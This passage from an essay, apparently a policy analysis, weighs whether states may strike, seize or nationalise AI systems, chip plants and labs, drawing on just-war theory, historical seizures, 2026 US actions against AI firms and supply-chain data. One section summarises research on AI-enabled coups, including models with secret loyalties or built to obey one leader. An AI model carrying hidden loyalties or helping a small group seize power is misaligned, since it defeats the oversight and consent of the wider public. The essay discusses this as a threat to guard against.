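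Dipert's own conditions are strict. The threat must endanger the nation's existence, the attack must be coming and unjustified, and waiting must make things seriously worse. The government must also have overwhelming evidence for all of this, and good reason to trust its sources because they have usually been right. Dipert adds a useful check on overconfidence. If a government can't persuade like-minded countries that have their own intelligence services, that is strong evidence that its case isn't good enough. A's ministers could apply this test now by showing their allies their file on B.

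Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed institutional checks on preventive force in "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004). A state would first put its evidence to the Security Council, and an impartial body would investigate after the state had acted. If the state's claims turned out to be false, it would face a penalty, such as having to compensate the victims. If a veto blocked the Council, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

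This answers Luban's worry better than a flat ban does, because a government that expects an audit has a reason to check its evidence. It would work tolerably well for denial, since investigators could examine the ruins of B's data centre and its surviving records, and A would still be an ordinary state that others could penalise. It would not work if A had taken B's system and gained a decisive strategic advantage, because no commission could then penalise A, even if A's fear of B had been unreasonable.

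### If subjection would be permanent

None of these writers had in mind a danger quite like superintelligence, and a defender of seizure can argue that this danger makes imminence the wrong test. States normally wait for an attack because they can still resist once it begins, and because a country that loses a war may recover. If B gained a decisive strategic advantage, A could neither resist nor recover. B might not even need to attack, since it could give A instructions that A had no means of refusing. In that case, A could never act under a rule that required an attack to be imminent.

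The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom offers further support. He holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. If the same is true of nations, B would wrong A by having unchecked power over it, even if B never used that power.

This argument would justify too many attacks. Small countries already live beside neighbours that could crush them, and if a neighbour's power were enough to justify force, each of these countries would have a standing right to attack.

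The argument can also justify an attack on a small probability of harm if the feared loss is large enough. Suppose A values its permanent independence at 1,000 and the losses from a strike at 50. If the strike would certainly work, multiplying probability by loss favours attack whenever the chance of subjection is above 5 per cent. At that threshold, 19 of every 20 countries A attacked would never have subjected anyone. If A values its independence at 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent and the figure rises to 199 in 200. Dipert's rough formula also multiplies the probability of harm by its size and by the danger of waiting, but he requires each factor to pass a minimum first. He lets the threat of total destruction lower the required certainty only slightly, and never as far as "somewhat likely".

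A minister can fairly reply that any minimum probability for using force is arbitrary, and that a government that ignores a 5 per cent chance of permanent subjection is risking its people's future. But a mistaken strike can also do permanent harm. If it starts a nuclear war, the attacking state can't undo the error, and people in the other state will have been killed over a plan their government never had.

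The permanence of the danger weakens the demand that an attack be close in time, but not the demand for evidence about what B intends to do. McMahan's patient may act a week early, and he would still be permitted to act if his paralysis were a year away but this were his last chance.

### Denmark's fleet and Norway's coast

States have twice attacked neutral countries on a large scale with the argument that they had to keep something valuable from an enemy.

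In July 1807, Napoleon and Tsar Alexander made peace at Tilsit and secretly agreed to press Denmark to close its ports to Britain. The British cabinet received reports that Napoleon also meant to use the Danish fleet. Denmark was neutral, and much of its army was in the south, guarding against the French. Britain sent a large force and demanded that Denmark become its ally and hand over the ships, promising to return them after the war. The Danes refused. In early September the British bombarded Copenhagen for several nights and then took the fleet. Estimates of civilian deaths from the bombardment range from about two hundred to two thousand.

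Britain was right about Napoleon's intentions. At the end of July he had ordered his foreign minister to make Denmark choose between war with Britain and war with France, though the British didn't know this when they decided to act. The operation kept the Danish ships from him. It also pushed Denmark into an alliance with France and a war with Britain that lasted until 1814, and it gave Russia a grievance to cite when it broke with Britain that autumn. The British found only a few of the large ships worth putting into service.

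On McMahan's account, the Danes were not liable to attack, since the threat came from France. Britain's only defence is that it had to wrong them to avoid a disaster. But less than two years earlier, Trafalgar had left the Royal Navy far stronger than its enemies, so it is doubtful that Britain's survival depended on the Danish ships. A modern court would also find that Britain had broken Article 2(4), whatever Napoleon was planning.

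Germany invaded Norway on 9 April 1940. The German war industry needed Swedish iron ore, which was shipped through the Norwegian port of Narvik, and the British and French were planning to cut off the supply. They laid mines in Norwegian waters the day before the invasion and had troops ready to land if Germany reacted. At Nuremberg, the defence argued that Germany had only forestalled an Allied occupation.

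The tribunal tested this claim against Webster's formula and rejected it. German records showed that the planners wanted bases for the war against Britain and were not acting to stop an imminent landing. At most, they might have prevented an Allied occupation later. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to defend itself. The judges held that someone else must be able to examine such a claim if international law is ever to work.

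An obvious weakness of the judgment is that the Allies had also planned to violate Norway's neutrality, and nobody tried them for it. This suggests that the Allied plan deserved the same scrutiny, but it doesn't show that Germany's defence was any better.

Now suppose that a neutral country, C, has the factories that make the best AI chips, and A fears that B will soon control them through pressure or invasion. A's ministers could say, as the British cabinet did in 1807, that C hasn't wronged them and that their evidence concerns B's plans. If A bombed or occupied the factories, it would be attacking people who were not liable, over a danger that was not imminent. By the standard applied at Nuremberg, A's own belief that the attack was necessary would not settle whether it was justified.

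The case is closer to the *Caroline* if B is already using data centres in C to attack A. British officials complained that the American authorities were "either unable or unwilling" to stop the rebels, and some governments still use that phrase to justify force on another state's territory. If C can't or won't stop the attack, A has a respectable argument for a narrow strike on the machines used in it. A would have no such argument if B were only renting computers in C to train a model.

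With the consent of C's government, A could instead help guard the factories, buy their output, or pay C to prepare to disable the machines if B invaded. The last option would deny B the factories without A taking them. C would decide whether to accept without the threat of force that Denmark faced in 1807, when Britain sent an army with its offer of an alliance.

### Why a right to deny is not a right to keep

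Suppose that A somehow meets every condition. B has announced that it will rule A, B's system is nearly ready, the allies have seen the evidence and agree, and A's soldiers are in B's data centre. What may the soldiers do with the model?

Webster's rule was that force must stay within the necessity that justifies it. As stated in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026), the rule limits purpose as well as method, since defensive force "must not exceed in manner or aim the necessity provoking it". The danger A acted against was that B would have the system. Once the soldiers have erased the weights and disabled the chips, that danger is over or at least postponed, and A needs a new reason for any further force. Dipert likewise holds that an attack must stop when the enemy no longer poses a threat.

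Someone who takes a knife from an attacker may hold it until the police arrive, but he may not keep it to threaten the neighbours, who may fairly ask what he intends to do with it. Keeping B's system would likewise give A power over dozens of countries that had never threatened it. The quarantine argument doesn't give A a right to keep the system either. A society that has to lock up a dangerous child owes him something in return and gains no right to his inheritance. Similarly, A would owe B's people compensation for the medicine and income they had lost.

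A's ministers have a serious answer. B's engineers still know how to build the system, so destroying one copy would delay B by a year or two at most. The ministers will say that only a state with the system can reliably stop B from rebuilding it, and that there is no higher authority to which A could hand the system.

If they are right about rebuilding, A may have a case for continued inspections in B, and perhaps for holding the weights under seal while other states arrange joint custody. Running the model, training it further or selling its services would each need a separate justification, and A would find it hard to argue that B's system was too dangerous for any one state to have while running it alone. As with any act of denial, A would also have to stop its own programme.

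The law of occupation makes a similar distinction for some private property. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an occupying army may seize privately owned munitions and communications equipment, but it must return them and settle compensation when peace is made. Whether AI chips belong in that category is open to argument. The rule is harder to apply to a copied model, because A can return the weights and still keep a copy.

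In 1807, Britain promised to return the Danish fleet if Denmark handed it over peacefully. After Denmark refused and lost, Britain withdrew its troops from around Copenhagen within about six weeks, as the surrender terms required, but never returned the fleet.

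## Taking over AI companies at home

A's ministers could avoid most of these legal and moral objections by taking control of AI companies inside A instead. Nobody in B would die, and international law leaves governments largely free to regulate or buy companies on their own territory. But control at home doesn't slow B's project, so it protects A only if it makes A's companies harder to steal from, helps them build advanced AI sooner, or ensures that the state can use what they build.

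### How much control?

A government can control much of what a company does without owning it. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with measures such as subsidies, export controls, small shareholdings and dependence on government contracts, and rarely with an open seizure.

| Degree of control | What the government can do | What it still can't do |
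|---|---|---|
| Review before release | See a model early and ask for changes | Stop the release, if the review is voluntary |
| Power to block | Keep a model off the market or away from foreigners | Make a company build anything |
| Equity stake | Share the profits and perhaps vote on the board | Direct the research, unless the stake is large |
| Compulsory supply | Make a company serve the state first | Run the company |
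| Public ownership | Decide what the company builds and who may use it | Make the staff stay |

More ownership doesn't always bring more control. Kalash discusses stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, without votes, in a separate public fund. Such a stake would give officials less say over a company than an order blocking its main product. (In 2025 the Dutch government took temporary powers over decisions at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia without buying a share.)

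A US president can compel a company to do work much more easily than take it over. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. The Act once included powers to requisition property, but Congress let them lapse in 1953. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for any property it takes.

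### What Washington did in 2026

The year's first big dispute was over military use of AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger. He still refused to allow the two uses, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk.

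Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could legally label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising officials, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work, whatever its motives, as ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that openly enforcing restrictions was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind. Legal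 or not, the label is an odd way to beat a foreign rival, since it deprived the military of one of the best American models.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. On 21 May, he had dropped a near-identical order with a 90-day review after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks told him it would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). A second directive, on 5 June, was meant to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster.

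A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models already on sale, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

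The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department tell a company that particular exports need a licence.

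Both grounds look weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users from a specific set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. The regulations treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that foreign developers can use a model's answers to train their own. But the same regulations don't count giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of technology, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the program's source code.

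The factual basis was also in dispute. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability. The department's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said the government had made its own assessment of the risks and that export control letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global reported.

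The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These commitments gave officials much more than the voluntary order signed four weeks earlier. By then, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government asked it to, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

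On 29 September, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord on outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. The accord was voluntary and seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. He did not say what powers it would have. Its report on AI's risks and the government's role is due in 120 days, or about the start of February 2027. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes the Force's head, Jay Clayton, making the rivalry argument, "The risk of not being first is high."

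A president can sway a company even when the public has no controlling stake in it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. It says the board announced that it didn't intend to bring him back, then reinstated him after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors.

Over the year, the administration reviewed models, blocked two of them and threatened to make supply compulsory, but the companies stayed privately owned. Its power came mostly from companies' reluctance to refuse it.

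### Arguments that don't need a rival

Some of the best-known plans for public ownership do not depend on A having a rival. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, paid in shares. His argument is about who should get the profits. He says that humanity's collective knowledge went into AI, so its wealth should benefit humanity.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He thinks a few rich men hold a weapon of mass destruction that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives, and he objects to how closely the industry works with the security agencies. His aim is nearly the opposite of nationalising AI to strengthen those agencies against China. He hopes the government can seize the companies under the Defense Production Act, but the Act as it stands doesn't let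 a president confiscate a company.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced bills that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on large models until a new department had written safety rules. According to Heffernan, who attacks the bills in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, companies that broke the law would risk forfeiting their assets. The bills would use this threat of seizure to stop the AI race at home.

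Trump has also described public stakes as a way to share wealth. On 5 June he said his team would look into "a partnership with the American public", and Buntz quotes him saying that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Voters who want dividends, a ban or a faster race could all support a takeover, but the state couldn't then satisfy all of them. A minister who wants to race B therefore shouldn't count Sanders's supporters as allies.

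### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument from rivalry in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected the companies to join a government-led venture more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon, and the core researchers to move to a secure site.

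His most convincing reason is the risk of theft. If B can copy A's weights and methods, A is funding B's programme as well as its own. Copying already seems to halve the American lead over China, so better security could extend that lead by many months. A single project would also have fewer places to protect. Suppose three companies each have a 20 per cent chance of losing their weights to spies in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one project with the same security.

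But B's spies would all target that one project, so its risk would rise. And security doesn't require public ownership. Lockheed developed stealth aircraft in secret as a private company, under government rules about who could enter the building and see the plans. A could impose similar rules on three AI companies without merging them.

Public control doesn't guarantee good security either. Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy* treats the Nvidia scandal as evidence that private companies can't be trusted with such technology. But Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had itself approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. The approvals included 225,000 chips for two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Officials who approved those sales might not guard a national project as strictly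 as Aschenbrenner hopes.

He also wants to combine the companies' efforts so they stop competing for the same chips and researchers. This would allow larger training runs, but A would have one attempt instead of several. If three companies each have an independent 40 per cent chance of making a necessary breakthrough this year, the probability that at least one will make it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. To match that, the merged project would have to be nearly twice as likely to succeed as any one of the three. If the companies are all trying much the same thing, as they often seem to be, A would lose less by merging them.

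The third reason is that a private executive shouldn't have a veto over national defence. Aschenbrenner finds it absurd to let the head of a start-up command a superintelligence when no one would let a company control nuclear weapons. According to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AGI might be better built as a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

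The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows when this argument applies. Anthropic's refusal was inconvenient, but OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon almost at once, so no company had a veto. A company would have one only if no other could match its system. That could happen if an early lead compounds, and a government would then have a good reason to want a legal right to the system. It might get that right without taking ownership, by legally requiring the company to supply it.

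### What a takeover could cost

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes or profit-sharing. He argues that companies in a market can find out which ideas work by trying them, whereas officials would have to decide in advance which companies and methods to support. He would rather deal with AI's problems through general taxes and regulations.

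Thierer's objection is strongest against ownership and weakest against review. A review before release mainly delays sales. The company can keep using the model internally and train its successor, so it would keep most of its research lead. That matters because Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months on average, which Musk and the others could have pointed out when they complained about the 90-day review.

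A could lose many of its researchers if it took ownership of its AI companies. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, estimated that in 2022 slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions came from China than from the United States. A secret government project would probably exclude many of them. The Fable order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's models. Some of the excluded researchers might go to work for B. In 1950, American officials revoked the security clearance of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom they suspected of being a communist. Five years later he left for China, where he led its missile programme.

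Foreign customers might leave too. Buntz reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told his readers that nobody abroad would trust an AI company partly owned by the American government, and compared this distrust to how Americans see Huawei. The Fable order gave customers a reason to worry even about companies with no government owner, since one letter to Anthropic cut them all off overnight.

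The most serious harm may be to A's own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems do the work of those people, a small group may no longer need anyone else's cooperation. The paper warns about systems openly built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

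A single secret project would make the first and last of these more likely. It would also remove the safeguard of having systems that won't do whatever the government asks. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons are a small example of this safeguard. In Hegseth's view, they gave a supplier too much power over the military, but to someone worried about a coup, they meant that a president needed the consent of at least one more group of people.

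Private ownership isn't safe either, since Davidson and his co-authors think a company's executives could attempt a coup. They recommend that developers build rules into the models against helping with coups, that outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the best systems. A public project could do all of this, but someone would need the power to make the executive branch comply.

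Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks that the American government will take control whatever anyone argues, because AI threatens its monopoly on force and the companies depend on its goodwill. He also thinks this control could last, because a government with the best AI could use it to watch anyone trying to catch up, monitor where chips go and widen its own lead. He therefore wants to divide control between civilian and intelligence agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outsiders. So far, the White House has kept most of the control. The president created the Super Intelligence Force by announcement and put his intelligence chief in charge. The Democratic majorities that take over Congress in January have promised investigations, which may begin to correct this.

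A's ministers feared permanent rule by a government that A's citizens couldn't remove. If the takeover gave A's own leaders that kind of power, it would cause much of what it was meant to prevent.

### How much control Beijing has

China's leading AI developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are mostly private companies as well, but the state has more control over them. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment. State investors own about 1 per cent of some Alibaba and ByteDance subsidiaries through "golden shares", which carry special rights. A 2017 law requires all organisations to support the intelligence services when asked, and in 2025 newspapers reported that the authorities had restricted foreign travel by some DeepSeek staff.

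Beijing could therefore take over its laboratories faster than Washington could, and with fewer legal obstacles, but it has not publicly merged them into one national project. An American official who says that the United States must nationalise because China already has is overstating what China has done.

### How the rival would read it

B's analysts would have to decide whether A's takeover was meant to protect A or to win a monopoly. Suppose they start with a 30 per cent chance that A wants a monopoly. They think that a government seeking one would merge its laboratories into a secret project 90 per cent of the time, and that a government wanting only safety would do so 30 per cent of the time. If A then merges its laboratories, the chance that it wants a monopoly rises to

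(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3),

or about 56 per cent. Suppose that governments that don't merge their laboratories impose strict security rules on private companies instead. A government seeking a monopoly would then do this 10 per cent of the time, and one wanting only safety 70 per cent. If A did so, the same calculation would give about 6 per cent. A would have gained much of the protection and made B less suspicious than before.

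A merged project would also be harder for B to watch. B can test a model that an American company sells, and it can usually assume the company wants customers. It can do neither with a secret government system, so it is more likely to assume the worst about the system's abilities and purpose. The project would be a more plausible military target too, because A could no longer say the data centres were mainly for drug research and customer service.

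A takeover could reassure B somewhat, because A's promise to hold back is more credible if its government runs the AI companies and can stop them. Aschenbrenner hoped that a large American lead would let the United States offer other countries a share of the technology's benefits in return for an agreement limiting it. But nothing would bind A to share once it had won. B would have more reason to believe A if the takeover came with a commitment B could check, such as an inspected limit on the number of chips the new project could use.

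## States that depend on one another's supplies and territory

State A could nationalise every AI company within its borders and still be unable to make an advanced chip, because no country can currently make one alone. The case for seizure mostly omits this dependence and describes states much as Hobbes described landholders, each with his own separate, enclosed land.

In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1999, first published in 1979), Charles Beitz attacks that picture. He argues that relations between states would resemble Hobbes's world without government only if four conditions held, and that real states meet none of them. Beitz wasn't writing about AI, so the last column of this table applies his conditions to the five premises.

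| Condition | Why Beitz thinks it fails | Premise that weakens |
|---|---|---|
| States are the only actors | Alliances, companies and networks of officials also shape what governments do | Rival |
| States are roughly equal, so the weakest can defeat the strongest | Some states are far stronger than others, even with nuclear weapons in the world | Permission, for strong states |
| States are independent of one another | Each state's prosperity and security depend partly on what others do | Success and Dominance |
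| Nobody can rely on others to keep rules without a superior power | States mostly keep rules on trade, post and health, though no world police force exists | Distrust |

The Rival premise assumes that B is a single actor. But the project in B may belong to a company that uses foreign chips, employs foreign engineers and wants foreign customers. The people involved have reasons to lobby B's government against a confrontation, though Beitz does not claim that such pressure always favours peace.

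Inequality between states makes Dominance more plausible, because a group of weak states may be unable to bring down a strong one. But it also weakens the strong state's excuse for not moving first towards peace. Hobbes excuses people from taking that step because it could get them killed, and Beitz points out that a strong state can often take it safely. If A has missile submarines and a large economy, it can take the risk of offering inspections first. A small country with neither can more plausibly claim that it had no choice.

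Beitz uses "independence" to mean that a state can run its internal affairs, leaving security aside, without regard to what other states do in theirs. A state that can't do this may need a rival's cooperation to get what it wants, and the rival's loss is no longer automatically its own gain. AI makes it hard to leave security aside, because hospitals and missile designers can use the same chips.

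Beitz's last condition also depends partly on independence. The penalties he lists for breaking rules include embargoes and exclusion from shared technology, which deter B only while B needs what the others would withhold. B's promise about superintelligence is therefore more credible if breaking it would cut off B's supply of chips, though postal treaties don't show that B would keep it.

A defender of the Hobbesian picture can grant much of this. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* accepts that trade, nuclear weapons and international organisations have tempered anarchy, but compares armies to insurance. However small the chance that nobody will come to help, a state that can afford an army will want one. That gives A a good reason to pay for its own defences, but not to raid B. Hobbes may not have disagreed with Beitz as much as his followers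 do. According to Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, Hobbes compared states to persons only in part, and thought that a state that could keep the peace at home was unlikely to start aggressive wars abroad.

### Who makes what

How far independence fails for AI depends on who controls its supplies. The shares below are estimates from 2024 and 2025.

| Part of the supply chain | Who controls it |
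|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia leads, and its main competitors outside China are also American. Huawei leads in China |
| Design software | Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA |
| Manufacturing | TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, nearly all of them in Taiwan |
| Machines for printing circuits | ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light |
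| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it |
| Rare earths | China refines about 91 per cent, according to the International Energy Agency |
| Data centres | The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI |

An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it and feeds it data. Rare earths are used in the motors of factory machines, the powders that polish silicon and the coatings that protect equipment.

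The United States has the strongest position, but it depends on Taiwan for manufacturing and on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines. TSMC began making advanced chips in volume in Arizona in late 2024, but in 2025 AI processors from that plant still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to their memory. China can make much of what it needs to a lower standard, and it could hurt everyone else by withholding rare earths. The Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, can stop any country from opening a new leading-edge chip plant by withholding its machines.

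This only partly weakens the Dominance premise. If B announced that it meant to rule everyone, its suppliers could cut it off. But B's installed chips would keep working for years, so a cut-off would slow the growth of B's power without disarming B.

### Taking Taiwan's plants

An army that captured TSMC's factories undamaged would initially hold the buildings, some of the most expensive machines in the world, a stock of finished chips and many unfinished ones. A wafer, the disc of silicon on which a plant prints its chips, takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory. If the line ran for one more month and then stopped, the army would get about one month's output, and the other two months' worth of unfinished chips would be scrap.

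Chip fabrication requires steady conditions. An earthquake in January 2025 left TSMC's buildings standing but cost the company about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), mostly in ruined wafers.

Electricity would probably run short first. Taiwan imports about 96 per cent of its energy and stores enough natural gas for roughly eleven days, so a blockade could stop the plants within weeks. Chemicals would run short next, including the light-sensitive coatings that come mostly from Japanese firms and spoil within months. ASML's most advanced machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, which slowly fouls a mirror that only ASML can replace. The company keeps engineers at customers' plants for such work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could also disable the machines remotely.

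After several months the army would be short of parts, software support and many of the people who knew how to run the production line. It would still have the photomasks for existing chips, so it could keep making those while the machines lasted, but Nvidia would not send it new designs.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they rely on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States. He had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion, but the supply chain supports his claim. Suppose the factories need 20 foreign inputs that each have one good supplier, and the occupier has a 90 per cent chance of replacing each one within a year. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of replacing them all in that time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

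Suppliers in America, Japan and Europe would almost certainly stop serving TSMC's plants if China captured them. They might keep serving the plants under American control, so America is the state best able to run them after a seizure. But it also has the least to gain from one, because American companies can already buy TSMC's chips.

None of this protects the plants from a state that only wants to keep them from its rival, because that state could simply destroy them. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy the plants itself. That threat works only if China needs them. American rules already prevent TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers, so those customers would lose less from the plants' destruction than American ones would. In AI alone, China might even benefit. But it would also suffer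 from the wider economic damage of a war over Taiwan, which Bloomberg Economics has estimated would cost the world about $10 trillion.

This kind of denial also works slowly. If B had planned to double its computing power between January and December, losing all new chips would leave it in December with what it had in January. That is half of what it had planned, but it might be enough for B's final training run.

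### Does conquest pay?

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether a conqueror can profit from a modern economy. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman concluded that a ruthless one can. Germany extracted huge sums from occupied Western Europe, and economists have since estimated that France's payments exceeded half of French output in 1943. Railways, tax offices and police records let a fairly small occupying force collect a great deal, and city workers who need wages have little choice but to keep working. When France occupied Germany's Ruhr valley in 1923, workers refused to cooperate and France got little coal, but deliveries recovered after the German government ran out of money to support the resistance.

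Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquering a rich country now yields less because multinational companies spread production over many countries. The conqueror captures only part of the process, and foreign investors are unlikely to replace what is missing. Brooks limits this claim to the most advanced economies and doesn't think conquest has become unprofitable everywhere.

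For chip factories, Brooks has the better argument. Most of what Germany took from France was money, food and basic industrial goods, which a conqueror can use without much help from abroad. Germany also controlled most of the continent, so it held many links of the same supply chains. To do the same with AI chips, A would have to control Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and parts of Germany and California.

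A complex plant can stop producing after an army takes it intact. In March 2022 Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which had supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Its last reactor stopped generating that September, and the station supplied no electricity for at least the next three years.

Skilled people can be more valuable to seize than factories. In June 1945, before handing the German city of Jena to the Soviet army, American troops moved about eighty managers and scientists of the optics firm Zeiss to the west. The Soviets later dismantled most of the factory and shipped it home. The group that went west founded a new company in Oberkochen, whose successor now makes the mirrors in ASML's machines. The Americans succeeded in seizing know-how, but the benefits took decades to arrive, and the United States had just won a war.

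Data centres fit Liberman's account better than chip factories do. A captured data centre needs power, cooling and a modest supply of spare parts, and it could run the occupier's own models for several years. If A wanted to seize something it could use within a year, it would take data centres, although their owners would try to wipe or disable the machines first.

### Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took a much milder step than conquest when it intervened at Nexperia, a chipmaker with its headquarters in Nijmegen. Nexperia sells transistors, diodes and other simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It had more than 15,000 employees (Hoefnagel, 2025, *Government intervention at Nexperia leads to concerns over chip shortages*), and the Chinese company Wingtech had owned it since 2019. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then sent most of them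 to Dongguan in southern China, where workers cut them up and packaged the chips.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" at the company and says the aim was to keep its products available in an emergency. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year. No minister had used the Act since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A court in Amsterdam separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and removed most of Wingtech's voting rights.

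China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda had to stop making some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi at the end of October. On 19 November the Netherlands suspended its order, and the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described China's steps to restore supply as "a show of goodwill".

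The order had lasted seven weeks. The Dutch government had undisputed legal authority over the headquarters but none over the packaging plant, and its attempt to prevent a shortage had helped to cause one. The order also did not keep the company together, though a defender could say that Zhang was putting the European factories at risk and that doing nothing would have been worse. There is some evidence for this defence. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation, citing signs that he had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues and had restricted the powers of European managers.

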